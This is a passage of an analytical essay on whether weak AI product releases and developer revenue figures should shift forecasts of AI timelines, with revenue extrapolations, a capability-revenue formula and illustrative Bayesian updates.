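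The clearest evidence is of limits on supply. Fable 5 became unavailable under a government order and returned when the order ended. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan for nearly three weeks because it already had too many.

### Verdicts

The table's confidence level for each named cause is a judgment based on how many of the other four causes the evidence can rule out.

| Release | Main cause of the weak result | Confidence |
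|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pro, early 2025 | Cost to OpenAI; demand was strong | High |
| o1-pro in the API | Price to developers | Low |
| GPT-4.5 in the API | Cost, to developers and in chips | Moderate to high |
| Operator and ChatGPT agent | Capability and reliability | Moderate to high |
| Atlas | Slow integration | Moderate to high |
| Sora: loss of users | Limited capability, in that few people wanted more of it | Moderate |
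| Sora: closure | Cost to OpenAI and better uses for the chips | High |
| Mythos, Fable 5 in June 2026, GPT-6.1 Astra | Supply limits | High |
| Ride booking by agents | Too little time to save | High |
| Other shopping by agents | Reliability, access to shops, or habit | Low |

The verdict on o1-pro is weak because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it sold badly, and because price was not its only drawback. There is no verdict on OpenAI's $500 plan, because the company has published no sales figures for it, or on the reported agents priced at $2,000 to $20,000 a month, because they never went on public sale.

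GPT-4.5's high price and the shortage of chips to run it both resulted from the model's size, so separating them would not change much. Limited capability also played a part, because for most work GPT-4.5 was not enough better than GPT-4o to justify a bill about 26 times as high. A version with the same scores at $2.50 would probably have found many users, as GPT-4.1 did at a similar price.

The inequality doesn't apply to Sora, because people who watch funny videos have no task to hand over. The app did what it promised, but most people who tried it lost interest. Its loss of users is a capability problem only in a broad sense of "capability".

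The 50 seconds Khosrowshahi cited is nearly enough by itself to explain why the booking agents sold little. The case still supports Patel's argument less than it seems to, because even a model that learned on the job could save a rider only a few seconds.

Operator and ChatGPT agent are the releases that Patel's explanation fits best. Price can be ruled out, anyone who paid could get the product, and use fell when integration should have raised it. The remaining explanations are limited capability and poor reliability. OpenAI's published trials of Operator don't distinguish between them, because the agent never failed at some errands and usually failed at others.

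The public evidence can't show how much of ChatGPT Work's later success came from its model, because OpenAI changed so much else at the same time. Patel would credit the model, while Narayanan and Kapoor would point to the file access and the employers' controls. OpenAI could find out by giving one group of firms the old model with the new file access and another group the new model without it, but it has published no such trial.

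## How forecasters have used revenue, and what a weak release should change

Patel takes AI developers' modest revenue as a sign that their models lack something important. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in June 2024 that revenue might well stay modest until shortly before AI transformed the economy. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he reasoned that a firm gets little from a chatbot until someone connects it to the firm's data and reorganizes work around it. Developers might finish a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a firm can take on much like a new employee, before most firms had adapted to the weaker models in between, and revenue would then jump.

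On this account, the weak sales of Operator or GPT-4.5 are almost no evidence about timelines. AI developers may also be the customers who matter most for AI progress, since they can use agents to build their next models whether or not other businesses buy them.

Aschenbrenner's theory predicts low revenue until AI can serve as a drop-in worker, so high revenue before then can count against it, but low revenue can't. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were selling more than $100 billion a year of systems that fall well short of a drop-in worker, though coding agents may already be close enough to one for software firms. If integration is instead easier than Aschenbrenner thought, slow adoption by customers is a weaker explanation for the products that sold badly.

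### Revenue against the calendar

The simplest way to use revenue is to extend its past growth into the future. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025, depended on rapid revenue growth. In it, the fictional company OpenBrain automates its own AI research in 2027, which takes an enormous amount of computing power. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of the scenario, worked out how OpenAI could pay for that much computing by reaching $100 billion in annual recurring revenue by mid-2027. Starting from an estimated $7 billion in early 2025, revenue would have to triple every year.

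The leading developers have roughly matched or beaten that path. A company growing steadily from $7 billion to $100 billion would have had a run rate of about $37 billion at the end of July 2026, when Anthropic reportedly had $65 billion and OpenAI roughly $40 billion. By the end of November, that company would have reached about $53 billion, and OpenAI was at $50 billion. But revenue can exceed a forecast even when overall progress is slower than forecast. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was advancing at only 70% to 90% of the speed in its scenario.

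The scenario also included some disappointing products. It described the agents of mid-2025 as personal assistants that could order a burrito but struggled to win wide use. ChatGPT agent had a similar reception, so people who thought AI research was two years from being automated had predicted something like its failure.

In autumn 2026, FutureSearch (2026) forecast OpenAI's run rate for the end of June 2027, with a median of about $95 billion and an 80% range of $64 billion to $144.5 billion. It assumed that OpenAI would end 2026 at $63 billion to $68 billion and then grow by 20% to 25% a quarter. If OpenAI instead ends the year at its November level of $50 billion and then grows at the same rate, it will reach $72 billion to $78 billion by June and $100 billion in the last months of 2027. Two months without growth would have delayed the scenario's $100 billion mark by three to six months,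 at least for OpenAI.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project tried a cruder extrapolation for the whole frontier industry. Revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach close to $100 trillion, nearly the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admitted that there was "something silly about this", because every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually leveled off. It still gave the method some weight, reasoning that AI could in principle do any kind of work. But it couldn't say how much revenue would mark the arrival of human-level AI, and it preferred to extrapolate capabilities directly.

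OpenAI projected far less revenue for itself than the 4.1-fold extrapolation would suggest. In February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported, from a person familiar with the matter, that the company projected revenue above $280 billion in 2030. OpenAI had expected $13 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025), so its revenue would have to grow about 1.85-fold a year to reach that figure. The 4.1-fold extrapolation puts the whole industry at $23 trillion by the end of 2030, and a third of that would be 28 times OpenAI's projection. A company that is raising money has little reason to understate its prospects.

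### Revenue as a function of capability

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a more careful version of the method to its forecasting model. It related revenue to capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The group found that revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points of ECI:

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

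In the formula, R₀ is the leading developer's run rate today, E₀ is the best ECI score today, and R is the leading developer's run rate when the best score reaches E. Each extra point raises revenue by about 17%. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. At that pace, revenue would grow about 8.6-fold every year under the formula.

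Basing the forecast on capability instead of the calendar has the advantage that predicted revenue grows more slowly if a shortage of data centers slows model improvement, and faster if AI speeds up AI research. To get a date for Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading developer would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, the forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have at that point and calculate when the formula reaches that amount.

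They list several weaknesses. Revenue also depends on how much computing power a developer spends on customers instead of research, and on how much it charges above its costs, and it may not keep growing exponentially with ECI. They tried to allow for this in their parameters. Anthropic's run rate had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expected a slowdown soon, so their median estimates of the current growth rate were five- to sevenfold a year. With ECI rising by 15 points a year, that means revenue grows tenfold for every 18 to 21 points instead of every 15.

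The 15-point figure also depends on which companies' revenue is counted. The table compares the formula with the combined run rate that You and Bye report for OpenAI and Anthropic, and with the best ECI scores in Epoch AI's data.

| Period | Rise in the best ECI score | Growth the formula implies | Growth of the combined run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 126.2 to 142.7 | 12.6 times | 3.1 times |
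| 2025 | 142.7 to 155.1 | 6.7 times | 4.6 times |
| January to August 2026 | 155.1 to 162.5 | 3.1 times | 3.5 times |

Over the whole period the best ECI score rose by 36 points and combined revenue grew 50-fold, or tenfold for every 21 points. Anthropic's revenue went from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $65 billion in July 2026, or tenfold for every 11 points. If the best score rises 14 points a year, the next tenfold rise in revenue would take about 9 months at Anthropic's rate, 13 months by the group's formula and 18 months at the combined rate. In 2024 combined revenue grew much more slowly than the formula implies, and in 2026 it grew slightly faster. Customers may have been catching up with models that were already good, or they may value the latest ECI points more than the earlier ones.

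One of the model's three methods uses revenue. The second extends METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. The third, which gets the most weight, extends estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date for Automated Coder. But he had guessed the parameters for each, and the forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously favored answers they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog quoted a weight of 49.9% for the programmer-speed method, with a median date of October 2027, which would leave about half the weight for revenue and METR's measurements combined.

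### What the formula expects from GPT-4.5

The formula takes the best score of any model, so a release that sets no record should not change revenue. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8. Anyone who used the formula in February 2025 would have expected no extra revenue from GPT-4.5 and learned nothing from its weak sales.

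GPT-4.5 set a record among models without trained reasoning, about two points above Epoch AI's trend line for them. That supports the view that larger pretraining still worked. GPT-4.1, its much cheaper replacement in the API, scored 137.5 on the index, too close to GPT-4.5's score to distinguish the two models.

The formula can hold even if a record-setting model sells poorly. In June 2025, o3-pro raised the best ECI score by less than half a point, which corresponds to about 7% more revenue under the formula. That increase could have come entirely from cheaper models of the same generation. Operator, Atlas and the Sora app have no ECI scores of their own, so their failure would show up in the formula only if it lowered a developer's total revenue.

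### Thresholds

An August 2026 Epoch AI analysis by You and Bye starts from the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. Revenue grew 3.5-fold in less than eight months, a pace that would be 7.5-fold over a full year if it continued. Growth had been about threefold in 2024 and more than fourfold in 2025, so it sped up as the companies got bigger, which almost never happens.

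They offer two readings. In the first, the revenue growth of 2026 was a temporary burst. Sales of a new technology usually follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off as the market fills. Long-running growth can be a series of these curves, each starting when the product becomes good enough for a new use. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022, including ChatGPT's first month. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised it to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye suspect that coding agents crossed a similar threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, growth could slow again until AI systems can take on large projects or automate office work outside software.

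On the other reading, AI has no fixed market to fill, and each year of rapid growth is evidence that it is on its way to transforming the whole economy. You and Bye don't choose between the two readings. They think the answer depends partly on how much of the growth comes from better models and how much from diffusion, meaning more people using existing models. Diffusion slows after a few years, while better models can keep starting new growth curves. If combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027 and models then stop improving, they expect diffusion alone to make AI a trillion-dollar industry eventually. If revenue instead triples every year, it will match today's world economy in about six years. They call that calculation very naive and use it only to show that growth must either slow within six years or reshape the economy.

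On the threshold reading, weak sales don't rule out commercial success soon afterward. In 2021 GPT-3 was a niche product that brought in at most tens of millions of dollars a year, but a forecaster who concluded that language models had little commercial future would have been wrong within two years. Similarly, ChatGPT agent's collapse in 2025 suggests that computer-use agents had not yet crossed their threshold, but not how far away they were. Test results are better evidence of that distance, and the best agents' scores on long office tasks rose quickly in the second half of 2026.

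But not every weak product leads to a successful one, as GPT-3 did. People can always find a small predecessor when they look back from a success, and nobody counts the small products that stayed small. The threshold reading would be stronger if somebody had predicted which weak products would sell well after crossing a threshold.

### Objections to revenue as evidence

Some critics think high revenue can mislead. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog trusts revenue least of the three methods, because much of it in 2026 came from companies trying AI out and from computing deals that suppliers had financed. Such sales could keep rising even if models stopped improving. Sales to companies that are only trying AI out should fade after a year or so, which gives forecasters a way to check for them. Another commenter pointed out that a developer can sell more computing time without getting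 much closer to AI that works without human programmers. This objection applies especially to Automated Coder, since revenue also includes advertising in ChatGPT.

Others think low revenue can mislead because competition may hold prices down. If several developers offer models of similar quality, customers will pay little more than the cost of running them, even if the models are very capable. Revenue then gives only a lower limit on how useful the models are. The 2025 Epoch AI article cites an estimate that consumers get about ten times as much value from AI as they pay for it. On this argument, high revenue is stronger evidence of capability than low revenue is evidence against it. OpenAI's price cuts in 2026 make its flat autumn revenue hard to interpret for the same reason.

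Growth usually slows as companies get bigger. Epoch AI looked for American companies that had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within a decade and found seven in fifty years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and the typical company in the group grew by about 30% a year. Only Nvidia (twice), Gilead Sciences and Cheniere Energy had more than doubled revenue in a year from above $10 billion, and Gilead and Cheniere then stalled and shrank. On that record, OpenAI's plan to reach $100 billion in 2028 looked improbable.

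OpenAI planned to multiply its revenue by 2.3 in 2026, to about $30 billion. It earned about $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. If its run rate stays at $50 billion through December, it will earn roughly another $12.5 billion in the fourth, bringing the total for those three quarters to about $29 billion. With the first quarter included, OpenAI would then beat a plan that had looked historically unlikely, even though it missed several of its own newer targets that year.

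Long extrapolations of revenue depend heavily on how fast growth slows. Data from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies suggest that their growth rates fall by a third to a half with every doubling of revenue. If combined revenue starts at $105 billion, initially grows 3.5-fold a year, and its growth rate falls by a third with each doubling, it takes about three and a half years to reach $1.7 trillion and 35 years to reach $100 trillion. Without any slowdown, it reaches those levels in 2.2 and 5.5 years. Growth sped up in 2025 and 2026, contrary to this pattern, but two companies over two years are a weak basis for ignoring it over the next six.

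Investors also seem to expect a slowdown. Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion for its November listing, according to The Straits Times, and by early December its shares were 45% above the listing price. If it listed at that valuation, it was worth about $2 trillion by then. If its revenue tripled every year from $65 billion, it would reach nearly $1.8 trillion a year by mid-2029. Investors who expected that growth would be unlikely to value the company at only about one year of its future sales.

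Eli Lifland, another forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has asked which revenue one should extrapolate, since OpenAI's and Nvidia's give different answers. He also points out that base rates don't help predict whether a company's revenue will grow to the size of the world economy, because none ever has. Defenders of the method reply that forecasters should watch for growth that lasts unusually long at unusually large scale, rather than blindly extend the trend. Most companies find one successful product and then improve it slowly. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep finding new ones, the most likely reason is that the underlying models are becoming useful for more kinds of work.

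Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doesn't much like the method but worked through a version of it in 2025. He assumed that AI companies would earn about $20 billion that year, half of it in the United States, and that revenue would triple annually. He also assumed that AI adds ten dollars to the economy for every dollar the companies earn. AI would then account for 20% of American output, about $6 trillion, when American AI revenue reached $600 billion. Growing 60-fold from $10 billion at that rate takes nearly four years, so AI would reach that share around the first half of 2029. If AI adds only three to five dollars per dollar of revenue, it would get there about a year later. Greenblatt put the chance of passing $600 billion before 2030 at roughly 35%, and concluded from revenue that very short timelines are plausible but long ones can't be ruled out.

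Revenue has since exceeded his assumption. If half of the $105 billion in August 2026 came from the United States and US revenue tripled every year, it would reach $600 billion in late 2028. But he doubts that growth will continue, and one good year doesn't show that it will.

### A worked update

A forecaster can make the effect of a weak release explicit with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The rule for updating is:

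odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if timelines are short ÷ probability of it if they are long)

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40% probability that timelines are short, meaning that Automated Coder arrives before 2030. Her odds are 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. Then a prominent product sells badly, which she thinks had a 50% chance of happening if timelines are short and a 70% chance if they are long. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, which lowers her odds to 0.48 and her probability of short timelines to 32%.

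She also learns that the developers' combined revenue has grown at a record rate. She gives that a 40% chance under short timelines and a 10% chance under long ones. The likelihood ratio of 4 raises her odds of short timelines to 1.9, a probability of 66%. Had she heard only about the growth, she would have ended at 73%, so the weak product lowers her final estimate by seven percentage points.

These inputs are illustrative, and the 10% matters most. Someone who thinks AI could become a huge but ordinary industry, as smartphones did, will find record growth less surprising under long timelines.

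| Chance of record growth if timelines are long | Likelihood ratio | Probability of short timelines after both observations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 66% |
| 20% | 2 | 49% |
| 30% | 1.3 | 39% |
| 40% | 1 | 32% |

The 50% and 70% for the weak product may also be wrong. Products fail often in any scenario, and short timelines give developers extra reasons to abandon them. When models improve quickly, a cheaper successor soon replaces an expensive model, as GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4.5. Developers also gain more from using their chips to train the next model. If fast progress makes withdrawals more common, the two probabilities could be equal, and the forecaster would learn nothing about timelines from the weak product.

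A forecaster who counts several failures can also go badly wrong if she leaves out the successes. Suppose developers released ten products, of which five sold poorly and five sold well, and that a product fails 50% of the time under short timelines and 70% under long ones. If she counts only the failures and treats each as separate evidence with a ratio of 0.71, the combined ratio is 0.19, and her 40% probability of short timelines falls to 11%. But a product succeeds 50% of the time under short timelines and 30% under long ones, so each success has a ratio of 1.67. All ten products together have a ratio of 2.4, which raises her 40% to 61%. The full record favors short timelines because she would expect seven failures under long timelines and five under short ones. A list made up only of disappointments, such as GPT-4.5, ChatGPT agent, Atlas and Sora, can't support an update unless she also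 counts Claude Code, Codex and ChatGPT Work.

The failures are not independent either. ChatGPT agent, Atlas and the booking agents all relied on models that use websites, so a forecaster who already knows that such agents were unreliable or saved little time should expect all three to struggle. OpenAI's chip shortage helped end both Sora and GPT-4.5 in the API. If the first failure has a ratio of 0.71 and each of the next four adds only 0.95, five failures lower her 40% to 28%, not 11%. Claude Code and Codex sold for much the same reasons, so the successes also overlap and the 61% is too high.

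Companies sometimes drop one product because another is doing better. OpenAI closed Sora partly because coding agents offered a better return on the same chips. A forecaster who has already counted the growth in coding revenue should barely change her forecast because of Sora's closure, though it may be a small additional sign of how valuable coding agents had become. Sora's loss of users is separate evidence about people's taste for short videos.

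### How large a miss would have to be

A forecaster who relies on revenue should care more about the total than about any one product. Suppose the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would most likely quadruple over a year if timelines are short and double if they are long, with about a two-thirds chance in either case of landing within a factor of 1.65 of that middle value. The table starts from the August 2026 figure of $105 billion and a 40% probability of short timelines.

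| Growth over the year | Run rate in August 2027 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $158 billion | 0.17 | 10% |
| 2 times | $210 billion | 0.38 | 20% |
| 2.5 times | $263 billion | 0.71 | 32% |
| 3 times | $315 billion | 1.2 | 44% |
| 4 times | $420 billion | 2.6 | 64% |
| 5 times | $525 billion | 4.9 | 76% |

Growth of about 2.8 times, to just under $300 billion, would not change the forecaster's estimate. Growth of 2.5 times has a likelihood ratio of 0.71, the same as the weak product in the worked example. The two outcomes differ by about $35 billion in run rate, so in 2027 a single product would have to fall roughly that far short of expectations, with nothing else making up for it, to justify that ratio.

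The $1.4 billion that OpenAI cut from its forecast for 2025 agent revenue was 11% of the $13 billion it expected to earn that year. Under the same assumptions, an 11% shortfall in total revenue would have a ratio of about 0.75, which is not trivial. But total revenue did not disappoint. It was 3.5 times the $3.7 billion of 2024, and would have been 3.9 times with the missing $1.4 billion. At that pace of growth, OpenAI needed about a month to make up the difference. The $1.4 billion is just over 1% of the combined run rate of August 2026, and a shortfall of that size has a ratio of 0.96.

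The flat autumn of 2026 is the only case in this period where a weak release came with a revenue shortfall close in size to the one in the worked example. OpenAI's run rate of $50 billion in November was nearly 20% below its internal outlook, which was therefore about $62 billion. The $12 billion gap is around a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate. If the gap lasted and Anthropic gained none of the missing sales, it would count for about as much as the weak product in the worked example.

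Neither condition is certain. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's sales had surged after it launched GPT-6 in September. Growth from about $29 billion at the end of June to $50 billion by the end of November is still equivalent to 3.7-fold growth a year. Some customers may have gone to Anthropic, which receives 55% of companies' API spending on AI models, according to FutureSearch, compared with 31% for OpenAI. Restrictions on OpenAI's strongest models may also have held back sales.

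Anthropic's quarterly growth had already slowed, from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, The Straits Times reports, though 47% a quarter is still about 4.7-fold a year. A slowdown would justify a large update if both companies' growth fell below a doubling a year and stayed there for several quarters, while they had spare chips and were free to sell their best models. A stall in coding agents would matter most for Automated Coder, because that milestone is about programming, and it would be more informative than failed video apps and shopping assistants.

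Weak revenue, whatever its cause, can also slow AI progress directly. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, yet it has reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking. The company had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter and was losing $10.9 billion a quarter on an adjusted basis. Its reserves would last about three years if losses stayed level, but losses are likely to grow as the commitments fall due. In 2025 Epoch AI expected that if OpenAI missed its revenue projections, it would at least have to scale back its plans for new data centers. How far that would delay Automated Coder depends on how much progress comes from computing power. In most runs of the AI Futures Project's model, more than half of the progress towards human-level AI comes from better software, so a smaller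 buildout would slow progress but not stop it.
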